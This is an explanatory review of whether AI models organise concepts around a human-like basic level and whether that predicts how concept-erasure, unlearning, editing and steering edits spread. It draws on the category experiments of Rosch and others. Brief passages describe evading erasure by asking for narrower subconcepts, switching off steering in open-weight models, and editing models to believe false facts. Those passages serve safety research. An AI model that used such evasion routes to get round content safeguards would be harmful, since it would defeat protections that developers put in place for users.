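# Do AI models have a basic level of concepts, and does it predict how far safety edits spread?

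## The question, and what the levels and the edits are

The concept "dog" is narrower than "animal" and broader than "Labrador". Psychologists call this middle level the basic level, because people tend to use it first when they name or recognise a thing. AI developers who edit a trained model to stop it producing or using a concept also have to choose between broad, middling and narrow targets. It is an open question whether models organise what they learn around a middle level, as people do, and whether the level of the target affects how much else the edit changes.

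An image generator is a program that turns a written description (a prompt) into a picture. A developer who wants fewer weapons in its output could remove "weapon", "gun", or one model of rifle, such as the AK-47. If the developer removes "weapon", guns, grenades and swords should disappear. Kitchen knives should probably stay, though a knife in a raised fist is a harder case. If the developer removes only "gun", pistols, shotguns and the AK-47 should disappear, while swords and longbows should stay. Glue guns should also stay, since they share little with guns except the name. If the developer removes only the AK-47, "a soldier with a rifle" should still produce a soldier with a rifle, but never an AK-47. A prompt that describes the AK-47 without naming it should also fail to produce one.

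Most people could draw up these lists quickly and would disagree only about borderline cases, such as a museum cabinet of muskets. The editing software often starts with much less information, sometimes just the target's name. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises existing methods for reducing a safety standard with many aspects to one text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the target's name inside the model.

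### The levels, prototypes and typicality

Lupyan's *Categorization* (2026) describes categorising as treating different things as the same. A taxonomy is a set of categories nested by inclusion, so every Labrador is a dog and every dog is an animal. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, the study that gave the field most of its vocabulary, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) added that each category except the broadest sits wholly inside one category at the next level up. Everyday words don't always fit this rule. A gun, for example, can be a weapon, a piece of sports equipment and an antique at once.

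"Animal" is a superordinate category, whose members share only a few features. "Dog" is at the basic level, which Rosch and colleagues took to be the broadest level at which members still share many features. "Labrador" is a subordinate category, which adds some detail, but Labradors share most of their features with other breeds. Three levels are a simplification. Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* lists five, from collie through dog, mammal and animal to living thing.

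That line is the vertical dimension of a category system. Prototypes belong to the horizontal dimension, which relates categories at the same level. A prototype is a summary of the features most characteristic of a category, so for dogs it would include fur, four legs and barking. Typicality is how good an example of a category people judge a member to be. For example, a Labrador is a more typical dog than a Pekingese. Rosch argued that for natural categories, researchers have only people's judgments of typicality. She considered "the prototype" a convenient way of speaking about those judgments and warned against treating it as a thing in the head.

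AI papers use the word "prototype" more loosely. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a prototype is a point that a clustering program computes from image embeddings, and one concept has several. Finding prototypes of this kind in a model is no evidence that the model ranks a concept's members the way people do.

Rosch and colleagues began with thirteen candidate superordinates, including "weapon", and used nine. To stay in, a category needed at least three basic-level objects for which all five judges named the same single superordinate and agreed on at least two common subordinates. The final nine don't include "weapon", "vegetable", "toy" or "snake". So calling "gun" the basic level of weapons is a reasonable guess, and "rifle" or "pistol" might be the better candidate for some speakers.

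### Four kinds of edit

An edit, in the broad sense, is any deliberate change to a trained model aimed at one concept or fact. An alternative is to filter the training data and retrain the model, but this takes a lot of computing and doesn't work very well. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. Its makers spent 150,000 hours of processor time training version 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images. On a benchmark of 4,703 risky prompts, a nudity detector still flagged 417 of version 2.0's pictures, compared with 796 of version 1.4's.

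Concept erasure changes an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The method of Gandikota and colleagues shows how this can work. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step it predicts what part of the current image *x* is noise. Write ε(*x*) for the original model's prediction without a prompt and ε(*x*, *c*) for its prediction when the prompt names the concept *c*. The difference between the two is the pull of the concept on the picture. The editor then trains a copy of the model to make this prediction whenever the prompt names *c*:

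ε_new(*x*, *c*) = ε(*x*) − η [ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*)]

Because of the minus sign in front of the bracket, a prompt for a gun now pushes the picture away from guns, and the number η sets how strongly. The training needs no new images, since the original model supplies the training signal.

The effect of an edit depends on which parts of the model the editor retrains. Cross-attention layers carry the words of the prompt into the picture, and retraining only those removes the concept mainly when the prompt names it. Retraining the other layers removes it even when the prompt doesn't. Gandikota and colleagues recommend the first option for an artist's style and the second for nudity. The second also seems right for a gun that appears unrequested in a picture of a bank robbery. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), describes other methods that alter the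 text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. Developers use erasure against nudity, graphic violence, copyrighted material and the likenesses of celebrities.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked chosen knowledge. Xie and colleagues use the term narrowly, for removing the influence of particular training examples, often for privacy. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses it more widely, to mean that the updated model should no longer show the knowledge or behaviour that a set of examples demonstrates, while its performance on everything unrelated should stay the same. The wider sense suits safety better because nobody can list every document from which a model learned something like how to make a nerve agent. The main safety use is removing such hazardous knowledge, whether about chemical, biological,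 radiological and nuclear weapons or about cyberattacks.

A simple way to make a model unlearn something is to run training backwards, which is called gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned, to lower its error on a text. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the error on the texts to forget. Most later methods add a second term that protects the model's performance on a sample of texts to keep. Other methods change representations, the patterns of numbers that stand for an input or a concept inside the model. One of these, RMU, changes a layer so that text about the target produces a pattern pointing in a random direction, as Peleg, Singh and colleagues explain in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026).

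Knowledge editing changes one stated fact in a language model. For questions about levels, the most useful edits change what kind of thing a subject is. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) reassigned subjects to new categories, so that a Labrador became a type of cow. The edit contained only the subject and its new category, so whether the Labrador also took on the other properties of cows depended on what was already in the model.

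Editors can insert such a fact by adjusting a few weights directly, by stating it in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, or by further training the model on invented documents that assume it is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *Believe It or Not*, using false facts such as a standard cake-baking temperature of 450 °F. They say such edits matter for safety as a way to control what a deployed model treats as true. More ordinary uses include correcting outdated or biased answers and deleting private information.

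Steering adds a direction to a model's representations, or removes one, while the model runs, and leaves the weights unchanged. A method called Safree, for example, shifts a prompt's embedding away from the region that represents toxic concepts. Cai and colleagues intervene slightly later. They compare each prompt with stored prototypes of the unwanted concept and, if the closest one is close enough, subtract its influence at every step of image generation. This is nearly the same subtraction as in the erasure formula, but it happens while the model runs instead of during training. Steering takes little compute and is easy to undo, which is a weakness in openly published models because anyone who has the weights can switch it off. Like erasure, steering is used to keep sexual, violent or hateful content out of the output, but it requires no retraining.

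The four kinds of edit overlap. Some unlearning methods train the weights to steer representations, and many authors use "unlearning" for what others call erasure.

### Downward, sideways and upward spread

An edit spreads when it changes things other than the named target. Suppose the target is "gun". Downward spread is the effect on members of the category, such as pistols, shotguns and the AK-47. Sideways spread is the effect on siblings, the other categories under the same parent, such as swords and bows. Upward spread is the effect on the parent, "weapon".

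*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to building these directions into a test. Its tree runs from "vehicle" through "car" to "red car", with 79 everyday objects under 11 broad categories. The erase set is the target and everything below it, and the preserve set is everything else. The bottom level combines objects with sizes, colours and materials, but a red car is not a kind of car in the way a Labrador is a kind of dog.

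A safety edit usually needs to spread fully downward, because if it removes "gun" but leaves "AK-47", a user can get round it by asking for an AK-47. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) calls this problem hierarchical evasion. It treats everything below the target as part of the target, using WordNet, a database that links English words to the broader categories they belong to. The method also needs a guard against very general words such as "object" and "entity", because "car" and "apple" both descend from the top of the database and would otherwise count as relatives.

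An edit should also spread little sideways, to related concepts. If an edit meant to remove guns also removes swords, people who want pictures of medieval knights can fairly complain. Barez and colleagues call the two demands generalizability, meaning that forgetting carries over to other ways of expressing the material, and locality, meaning that harmless abilities survive. Peleg and colleagues point out that the demands are lopsided. The facts to forget make a finite list, though each can come up in many phrasings and indirect questions, while what has to survive is everything else in the model, which nobody can list. They call the two failures under-forgetting and over-forgetting.

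There are exceptions. A developer who removes a model's knowledge of one nerve agent may be happy to remove its knowledge of chemically related agents too. A knowledge edit, by contrast, aims to replace information rather than delete it. If an edit reclassifies a Labrador as a cow, the Labrador should gain the features that cows have and dogs lack, and keep those that both share. Powell and colleagues score these two groups of features separately.

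Upward spread is the least settled of the three. If guns are the typical weapons, a model asked for "a weapon" will often draw a gun, so successfully removing "gun" has to change what "weapon" produces. Presumably the model should still draw weapons, only other ones. The erase-and-preserve scheme of Saha and colleagues puts the parent on the side to preserve, which would suggest no upward spread. Peleg and colleagues have a similar case for language models, in which a model that forgets the Challenger disaster should still give the year of the shuttle's first flight. The match is loose because that relation is part to whole, not kind to kind.

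Many studies of unlearning record how far a concept is from the target, but not whether it is above, below or beside the target in the hierarchy. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorts the damage into three layers: the target, held-out passages close to it in meaning, and passages from other domains. A child, a sibling and a parent of the target could all fall in the middle layer, although a safety engineer wants the edit to affect each differently.

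### Why a basic level would not settle how edits spread

A model could have a privileged middle level, meaning that it names things at that level or keeps those categories most distinct internally, and the spread of edits could still depend on something else. The main rival explanation is similarity. Saha and colleagues found that concepts closer to an erased target degrade more, and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models. Neither result relies on levels.

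Similarity could also produce what looks like an effect of level. On Rosch's account, subordinate siblings share most of their features, basic-level siblings share fewer, and members of a superordinate category have little in common. If edits spread to whatever resembles the target, then removing "AK-47" should considerably damage the model's concepts of other rifles, removing "gun" should do less damage to "sword", and removing "weapon" should affect individual kinds of weapon only patchily. Similarity alone would predict this pattern, and knowing the levels would not improve the prediction.

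Engineers sometimes build a concept hierarchy from similarity, and a hierarchy built this way isn't evidence that hierarchy matters beyond similarity. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026), for example, clusters the concepts to erase by their similarity and then has a language model name the parent of each cluster, so jay, macaw and bald eagle are grouped under "bird".

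Word frequency is a second rival explanation. "Dog" is much more common than "Pekingese", so a model has seen far more text about dogs. Frequency also varies with typicality. The typical subjects that Powell and colleagues chose appear roughly ten times as often in a large text collection as the atypical ones.

Conversely, a model without a basic level might still respond differently to broad and narrow edits, because a broad target such as "violence" takes many visual forms and a single signal may capture only some of them. Cai and colleagues explain incomplete erasure this way.

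A clean test would edit targets at all three levels while holding frequency and similarity equal. No one seems to have published one, and it may not be fully possible. The basic level is partly defined by how similar its members are, so matching every target on similarity could remove the difference being tested. A more modest test would take a child and a sibling of the target that are equally similar to it and equally common, and check whether the edit spreads more to the child. If it did, the taxonomy would explain some of the spread that similarity does not. The comparison would still have to be repeated at each level to show that the basic level in particular matters.

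## Experiments with people: how the basic level was found and measured

Word frequency and similarity were already rival explanations when psychologists first measured the basic level in people. The main evidence for the basic level comes from twelve experiments by Rosch and colleagues. In four, they looked for natural groupings among the objects themselves, and in the other eight, they studied how people perceive, learn and talk about those objects.

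### Attributes, movements and shapes

In the first experiment, 200 students had a minute and a half per word to list the attributes of things like furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs. Each student saw words from only one level, so nobody was comparing levels. An attribute counted if at least six of the twenty students who saw the word listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. "Furniture" ended up with no attributes. Basic furniture categories such as "chair" averaged 7, and subordinates such as "kitchen chair" averaged 7.8. For musical instruments, the counts were 1, 8.3 and 8.7. For vehicles, they were 1, 11.7 and 16.8, with a larger rise from basic to subordinate because people know quite a lot about specific kinds of vehicle, such as sports cars and city buses.

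Another 200 students described the muscle movements they make when they use each object. A movement counted if at least four students listed it for the same body part at the same point in the sequence. They agreed on one movement for furniture, and on about twelve each for chairs, tables and lamps. Narrowing the category from chairs to kitchen chairs did not reliably add any movements, presumably because people sit on a kitchen chair much as they sit on any other chair.

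Both results depend on what people remember when they read a word. As a check, two paid volunteers each described twenty real or pictured examples of nine kinds of object. Both listed every attribute on the corrected lists.

The shape experiments used pictures instead of words. The researchers traced the outlines of objects, scaled them to the same size, laid one over another and divided the area they shared by the area they didn't. In 15 of 16 basic categories, an outline overlapped more with others of its own kind (a shirt with other shirts) than with other members of the superordinate (a shirt with a shoe). Outlines from the same subordinate category usually overlapped a little more, but this gain was always smaller than the gain from superordinate to basic.

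The researchers also made average drawings, with each line running halfway between the outlines of two objects. When both objects came from the same basic category, people named the object correctly for 25 of 32 drawings. When the objects came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a table, people identified the drawing as furniture no better than chance unless they could still make out one of the original objects. An average shape therefore seems to be recognizable for a basic category such as chairs but not for a broader one such as furniture.

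Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, re-sorted the attribute lists that Rosch and colleagues had collected. Parts made up 20% of the attributes listed for superordinate categories, 64% for basic-level categories and 60% for subordinate ones. They argue that parts explain why such different measures agree. A handle, for example, has a recognisable shape and is also where the hand goes, so an object's parts determine both how it looks and how people use it. Kitchen chairs and living-room chairs have the same parts and differ in other ways, such as size and softness. This is a good explanation, but for these object categories it isn't independent evidence, because it relies on the same lists.

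### Speed, naming and children

The experimenters said a name, showed a picture half a second later and timed how long people took to confirm that the two matched. People needed 535 milliseconds for basic names, 591 for superordinate names and 659 for subordinate names. Rosch and colleagues took this to mean that people first recognise a thing as a chair, then infer that it is furniture, or look more closely to see what sort of chair it is.

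The test may have been unfair to subordinate names, because half a second is not long to take in "cross-cutting hand saw". Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, left two and a half seconds between name and picture, and people without special knowledge of the subject were still fastest at the basic level. Dog experts who were not bird experts, for example, took 737 milliseconds to confirm that a picture showed a bird and 824 to confirm which kind.

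Hearing a basic name can also help people see an object. In another experiment by Rosch and colleagues, students had to say which side of a card held a picture partly hidden by a mask of coloured shapes. They got 81% right without a hint and 90% right after hearing the basic name. The subordinate name helped no more than the basic one, and the superordinate name didn't help.

When students wrote down what pictures showed, only one of their roughly 1,600 answers was a superordinate name and 14 were subordinate names. Even students who saw two kinds of chair in the same packet wrote "chair" for each. Other students from the same pool knew most of the superordinate and subordinate names when tested, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the result. Word frequency doesn't explain it well either. Of the 15 basic names that Rosch and colleagues could check, nine were rarer than their superordinate,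 and people used those nine just as readily.

Experiments with invented categories give better evidence against a purely verbal explanation. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, describe an experiment in which Murphy and Smith taught people names for made-up tools at three levels. The researchers gave most of the shared features to the middle level, and people verified membership fastest at that level. The words were new, so their history in English could not have produced the effect. The arrangement of features is therefore enough to create a preferred level, although word length and age of learning could still strengthen that preference in ordinary life.

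Children show the same preference. When three-year-olds had to pick which two of three pictures were "the same kind of thing", they were right 99% of the time if the answer was two cats or two cars, but only 55% of the time if it was, say, a cat and a fish. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The children could pair the cats more often than they could name them, which suggests that the grouping doesn't depend on knowing the word.

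Rosch and colleagues also asked four fluent users of American Sign Language which of the categories had a settled sign. For man-made objects and fruit, 90% of the basic categories had one, compared with 33% of the superordinates and 8% of the subordinates.

### Trees, fish and birds

For living things, the students' basic level appeared to be "tree", "fish" and "bird". Rosch and colleagues had expected these words to be superordinate and "maple", "trout" and "sparrow" to be basic, based on anthropologists' work on plant names. But the students listed many attributes for the more general words, and narrower words added few. After the judges' corrections, "bird" had 14 attributes, kinds of bird such as "sparrow" averaged 16, and narrower kinds such as "song sparrow" averaged 16.5. The movements showed the same pattern. The researchers left trees, fish and birds out of the tests of speed and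 of masked pictures, and counted the three words as basic names in the naming test.

Rosch and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that narrower groups such as oaks and maples, taken across all their varieties, overlap in tree shape, leaf shape and seeds. The second was that city students don't know enough about trees. The anthropologist Brent Berlin pointed out that people who name the plants around them meet only a few varieties of each, and those few may be quite distinct. Rosch and colleagues leaned towards the second.

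The original researchers located the basic level for three of their nine taxonomies, those of living things, after seeing the data, so the agreement between later measures is less impressive for living things than for furniture and tools. When other researchers repeated the work with tree experts, birdwatchers and undergraduates, the results for man-made things largely held, but no level of the biological categories met all the criteria for a basic level.

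### Typical members, prototypes and exemplars

The experiments so far treat all chairs as equally good chairs. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, set out to explain why some members seem better examples than others. They took 20 members each of six superordinate categories and had people list the attributes of every member. Each attribute scored a point for every member that had it. A member's family resemblance was then the sum of its attributes' scores:

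*F*(*x*) = Σ *n*(*a*), summed over the attributes *a* of member *x*,

where *n*(*a*) is the number of members, from 1 to 20, that have attribute *a*. A member scores highly if it has many attributes that are common in the category, even if no attribute belongs to every member.

This score closely matched people's ratings of typicality. The rank correlations (1 would mean the same order) ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. In the weapons list, gun, knife and sword came first, while words, foot and screwdriver came last. The five most typical weapons had nine attributes in common and the five least typical had none. Rosch and Mervis think people feel sure that all weapons must have something in common because they think of guns and swords, which do, and forget about screwdrivers.

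The same relation held within basic categories when people rated pictures of individual cars, chairs and lamps, with correlations of 0.94 for cars and 0.69 for lamps. Typical members of superordinate categories also belonged less strongly to other categories. These are correlations between two things people already know, but Rosch and Mervis got similar results with invented letter strings whose overlap they controlled.

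*Natural categories* (1978) reports a test in which thirty students judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" on two occasions. They consistently judged that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they disagreed about borderline cases such as bookends, and many changed their minds between sessions. A model that gives unstable answers about bookends would therefore be behaving as people do.

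It is tempting to conclude that people store a prototype of each category and compare new things with it. Exemplar theorists disagree. On their account people store many individual members, or exemplars, and judge a new item by its total similarity to them. In the usual version, with two categories A and B, the probability of putting item *x* in A is

*P*(A given *x*) = *S*_A(*x*) / [*S*_A(*x*) + *S*_B(*x*)],

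where *S*_A(*x*) is the sum of the similarities between *x* and every remembered member of A, and *S*_B(*x*) is the same sum for B. Nothing in this calculation represents the average member.

Typicality ratings can't easily settle the dispute. A robin resembles many remembered birds, so exemplar theory also predicts that people will rate it as typical. The family-resemblance score is a sum over category members and involves no stored average, and Rosch and Mervis said they weren't offering a model of mental processing.

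Single-prototype and exemplar theories make different predictions when a category has separate clusters. Suppose half the weapons a person has seen were guns and half were knives. Under a single-prototype theory, the best example of a weapon would be the average, an odd object halfway between a gun and a knife. Under an exemplar theory, an ordinary gun or an ordinary knife would be a better example. Giving each category several prototypes would also avoid the problem, but with enough prototypes the two theories become hard to tell apart.

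Atypical members can also be exceptions to the basic level. According to Tanaka and Taylor, Murphy and Brownell found in 1985 that people confirm that a penguin is a penguin faster than that it is a bird. Rosch and colleagues had predicted a similar effect for bean bag chairs and flamingos. The underlying hypothesis, as Murphy explains it, is that basic categories are both informative and distinctive. An informative category tells people a lot about its members, and a distinctive one is hard to confuse with its neighbours. "Robin" is informative but not very distinctive, since robins look like many other birds. "Penguin" is both, although it is at the same level of the taxonomy as "robin". If this is right, the basic level describes where such categories usually lie, but it won't hold for every member.

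### Putting a number on the trade-off

Rosch and colleagues proposed that basic categories have the highest total cue validity. The cue validity of a feature *f* for a category *c* is *P*(*c*|*f*), the probability that something belongs to the category given that it has the feature. Wings, for example, are a good cue to birds. A category's total cue validity is the sum of the cue validities of its features.

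Corter and Gluck describe a flaw that Murphy pointed out in 1982 in the measure used by Rosch and colleagues. Anything that is a bird is also an animal, so wings must be at least as good a cue to "animal" as to "bird", and a broader category never scores lower than a narrower one within it. Rosch and colleagues had noticed this problem and replied in a footnote that their measure was not a true probability and ignored how common each category is. They didn't give an exact formula for that version.

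The reverse probability, *P*(*f*|*c*), has the opposite problem. It is the probability that a member of the category has the feature, and it is generally highest for the narrowest category, because members of narrower categories vary less. For instance, a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general.

Corter and Gluck instead started from what a category is for. Suppose someone has to guess whether an unseen object has feature *f*, and guesses "yes" as often as the feature really occurs. The chance that the guess is "yes" and the object has the feature is *P*(*f*) × *P*(*f*), or *P*(*f*)². If the person knows that the object belongs to category *c*, the chance becomes *P*(*f*|*c*)². The improvement is the difference between the two. Adding it up over all features, and multiplying by how often the category comes up, gives category utility:

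CU(*c*) = *P*(*c*) Σ [*P*(*f*|*c*)² − *P*(*f*)²]

Their example is tabloid newspapers. All newspapers use black ink, so the ink adds nothing. If a third of newspapers are tabloids, and 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover compared with 60% of all newspapers, the category utility of "tabloid" is about 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36), or 0.15.

A toy world shows how the middle level of a hierarchy can be the basic level. Its objects are animals (dogs and birds) and vehicles (cars and trucks). Each of these four categories has two kinds, such as Labradors and Pekingese for dogs, and all eight kinds are equally common. Each superordinate category has one feature of its own, each basic category has three, and each subordinate category has one. A Labrador therefore has five features, because it inherits one from "animal" and three from "dog" in addition to its own.

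The world has 22 features in all. Two of them occur in half of all objects, twelve in a quarter and eight in an eighth, so the guessing score without any category is

2(1/2)² + 12(1/4)² + 8(1/8)² = 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 = 1.375.

This baseline has to include the features that a category lacks, because someone who knows that something is a dog also knows that it has no wheels.

| Category | *P*(*c*) | Guessing score once the category is known | Gain over 1.375 | Category utility |
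|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1/2 | 1 + 6(1/2)² + 4(1/4)² = 2.75 | 1.375 | 0.69 |
| Dog | 1/4 | 1 + 3 + 2(1/2)² = 4.5 | 3.125 | 0.78 |
| Labrador | 1/8 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 3.625 | 0.45 |

"Dog" best balances the quality of the guesses against the number of objects covered. "Labrador" allows the best guesses but applies to only an eighth of the objects. "Animal" applies to half of them, but knowing that an object is an animal reveals little about it. Summed cue validity in the same world would be 11 for "animal", 5.5 for "dog" and 2.75 for "Labrador", which illustrates Murphy's objection.

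The preferred level depends on where the features cluster, as Rosch and colleagues had argued, so it isn't always the middle one. If each basic category had only one feature of its own, "animal" would score 0.44 and "dog" 0.41.

Corter and Gluck tried the formula on people's attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. All nine basic categories scored higher than both their superordinates and their subordinates. The comparison with superordinates was uninformative, though, because each superordinate had been treated as the entire world. Learning that something is a fruit doesn't help if everything is a fruit, so the superordinates were bound to score zero. When Corter and Gluck added an artificial second superordinate for contrast, the basic level scored highest in only five of the nine cases. The second superordinate shared no features with the first, which probably exaggerated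 how distinctive "fruit" is. When they let the two superordinates share two features, two of the three basic fruits scored highest again.

The formula also gave the highest score to the middle level of Murphy and Smith's invented tools. It is a useful measure, but applying it to an AI model requires choosing a set of contrasting categories, and that choice can change the result.

### Experts, cultures and tasks

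Rosch and colleagues happened to test a former aeroplane mechanic, who listed far more attributes for planes than anyone else and pictured them from underneath. Tanaka and Taylor followed this up by testing 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices for the other group's animals.

In their own field, the experts listed about as many new features for "robin" or "collie" as for "bird" or "dog". They also confirmed names at both levels about equally fast. Bird experts took 635 milliseconds for names like "robin" and 616 for "bird", and dog experts took 608 milliseconds for the breed and 630 for "dog".

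Naming gave a more mixed result. Bird experts used the specific name for 74% of bird pictures, but dog experts named the breed only 40% of the time. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the groups differed because birdwatching is largely about identifying species quickly, whereas dog experts groom, train and breed one or two breeds. Only one of the dog experts had worked with any of the breeds in the test.

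Whether the basic level itself moved depends partly on how it is defined. Tanaka and Philibert (2022) describe a downward shift in recognition in *The Expertise of Perception*. Tanaka and Taylor were more cautious, noting that "dog" is still the broadest level at which the animals look alike, even to an expert. They concluded that the level below had become easier to reach.

Category utility supports the cautious reading. If each subordinate in the toy world has three features instead of one, to imitate an expert's lists, "dog" still scores higher than "Labrador", by 0.97 to 0.67. The formula could favour the specific name if *P*(*c*) stood for how often someone hears each name, which Corter and Gluck allow. Birdwatchers, for example, presumably seldom use the word "bird" when they tell each other what they have seen.

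Culture can have a similar effect. Tanaka and Taylor cite work on the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico, who usually identify a plant as, for example, an oak rather than a tree. Their children learn specific plant names before broader ones. For people who farm, the specific kind often matters more.

Reaction times also depend on the task. Murphy and Wisniewski found in 1989 that people can recognise an object's superordinate category as fast as its basic category when the object appears in a suitable scene. An experimenter can also speed up or slow down subordinate judgments by changing the wrong answers, because rejecting "setter" for a picture of a retriever takes more care than rejecting "apple". A single reaction-time result is therefore weak evidence for a fixed basic level.

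### Signatures to look for in a model

Any one of these effects could turn up in a model for a dull reason. A language model might say "dog" simply because people write "dog". The case becomes stronger if several measures pick out the same level, as they did for furniture and tools. A model with a basic level like the human one should show most of the following:

- Given a picture and no hint about how specific to be, it names the object at the middle level, even where the superordinate word is more common in its training text.
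- The number of features it associates with a category rises steeply from superordinate to basic and much less below that. For physical objects, most of the features gained at the basic level are parts.
- Its representations of two chairs are alike and clearly different from its representation of a table. The average of two chairs still counts as a chair, while the average of a chair and a lamp isn't recognisable as furniture.
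- It judges membership most easily at the middle level. Many models spend the same computation on every answer and so have no reaction time, which means that researchers need a substitute, such as accuracy or how early in training the distinction appears.
- Its ratings of typical members follow family resemblance, and its answers become unstable for borderline items like bookends.
- Atypical members are exceptions, so that "penguin" comes more easily than "bird".
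- Extra training on birds, or perhaps just a prompt to answer as an ornithologist, makes it more specific about birds and leaves its answers about dogs alone.
- Category utility, calculated from the model's own features and a stated set of contrasting categories, is highest at the level that the other measures pick out.

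## Theory: why a trained network would form levels, and how far an edit should spread

Category utility is highest at the level where categories are most useful for guessing features, but it doesn't explain why a network that learns by correcting its errors should favour that level. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out exactly what one very simple kind of network learns, and in what order. Such a network learns the broadest distinctions first, which at first seems to conflict with a preference for the basic level.

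### Why broad distinctions come first

The network has one input unit for each item, a hidden layer, and one output unit for each feature. Given "canary", it should switch on "can fly" and "can move" and leave "has petals" off. It is linear, meaning that each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up:

*ŷ* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

Here *x* is the item, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two sets of weights, and *ŷ* is the predicted list of features. A single layer could compute anything this network can, but the second layer changes the course of learning.

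Training starts from small random weights and corrects them in small steps. Under these conditions, the course of learning depends only on the table of which items have which features. Singular value decomposition splits this table into separate patterns. Each pattern has a strength *s*, a position *v* for every item and a weight *u* for every feature. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, a strong pattern puts the animals at one end and the plants at the other, and weaker patterns separate canary from salmon and oak from rose.

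The network's grasp of each pattern follows an S-shaped curve, with little progress for a long time and then a quick rise. The time to learn a pattern is roughly

*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε),

where τ depends on the size of the training steps and ε is the tiny strength at which the pattern starts. If one pattern is twice as strong as another, the network learns it in about half the time. A network with a single layer has no such order. Its learning time is τ ln(*s*/ε), which barely depends on *s*, so it learns all the patterns more or less together.

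Broad distinctions are usually stronger because they involve more items, as the toy world of eight kinds shows. A Labrador has five features, and shares four of them with a Pekingese, one with any bird and none with a vehicle. For a regular hierarchy like this one, Saxe and colleagues show that the squared strength of a distinction is the sum of an item's similarities to everything in its own category, including itself, minus the sum of its similarities to everything in the neighbouring category.

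- Animals versus vehicles: (5 + 4 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 11
- Dogs versus birds: (5 + 4) − (1 + 1) = 7
- Labradors versus Pekingese: 5 − 4 = 1

The strengths are the square roots, about 3.3, 2.6 and 1. If we ignore the logarithm, the network takes about a quarter longer to separate dogs from birds than to separate animals from vehicles, and more than three times as long to separate the two breeds. "Dog" had the highest category utility in this same world, so the most useful category need not be the first one a network learns.

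Saxe and colleagues did find a condition under which a network learns the middle level first. Neighbouring basic categories have to be opposites, so that where dogs have a feature, birds tend to have its reverse. If the similarity between a dog and a bird were −1 instead of 1, the first two figures above would swap, and the network would separate dogs from birds before it separated animals from vehicles. A basic-level advantage in learning is therefore possible, but they didn't measure whether real categories are opposed in this way. In their standard model of hierarchical data, the network always learns the broadest level first.

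### Typicality and coherence in the same theory

The decomposition also gives a definition of typicality. An item's typicality for a distinction is its position *v* on that pattern. On the pattern that separates birds from fish, typical birds lie at one extreme, typical fish lie at the other, and a rose is near the middle. The position is a weighted sum of the item's features:

*v*(*i*) = (1/*Ps*) Σ *u*(*m*) *o*(*i*, *m*), summed over the features *m*,

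where *o*(*i*, *m*) is item *i*'s value on feature *m* and *P* is the number of items. The family-resemblance score of Rosch and Mervis was also a weighted sum of features, but they needed a list of the category's members before they could work out the weights. Here the weights *u* come from the whole table. They are themselves an average of all the items, weighted by typicality, and for this reason Saxe and colleagues call *u* the category's prototype. It describes a contrast between two categories, so it is not quite an average bird.

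A typical item also gets a stronger response, because the pattern contributes *u*(*m*) × *s* × *v*(*i*) to the prediction of feature *m*. Typical items will therefore score better on any performance measure that rises with response strength, just as people respond faster to typical items.

Coherence measures whether a network can find a category at all. Suppose that a world of *N*ₒ objects and *N*_f features contains a category of *K*ₒ objects that tend to share *K*_f features. A member has each of these features with probability *p*, and all other combinations of object and feature occur with probability *q*. The coherence is

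*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / *q*(1 − *q*)] × *K*ₒ*K*_f / √(*N*ₒ*N*_f).

If a category's coherence *C* is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. In a world of 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, with *p* at 60% and *q* at 20%, a category of 40 objects and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it at least partly. A category of 30 objects and 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, so the network doesn't learn it. The formula assumes a large world and categories that don't overlap. For nested categories, Saxe and colleagues define coherence as the strength *s*.

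### How names can favour the middle level anyway

A network could separate broad categories first and still name things at the middle level. Saxe and colleagues point out that the evidence for broad-first learning comes largely from infants who can't talk yet, while most evidence for the basic level comes from naming at later ages. Rogers, Watling and colleagues (2005) report in the conference poster *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification* that the basic level's usual advantage reverses when adults have to verify categories quickly. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always identify the basic category first and work out the others from it.

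Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, showed how the two orders can coexist in a single nonlinear network that learned about 21 plants and animals. Each input combined an item with a context that specified the kind of answer wanted. For example, "pine" with a request for an everyday name should produce "tree". The network learned names the same way it learned that birds can fly.

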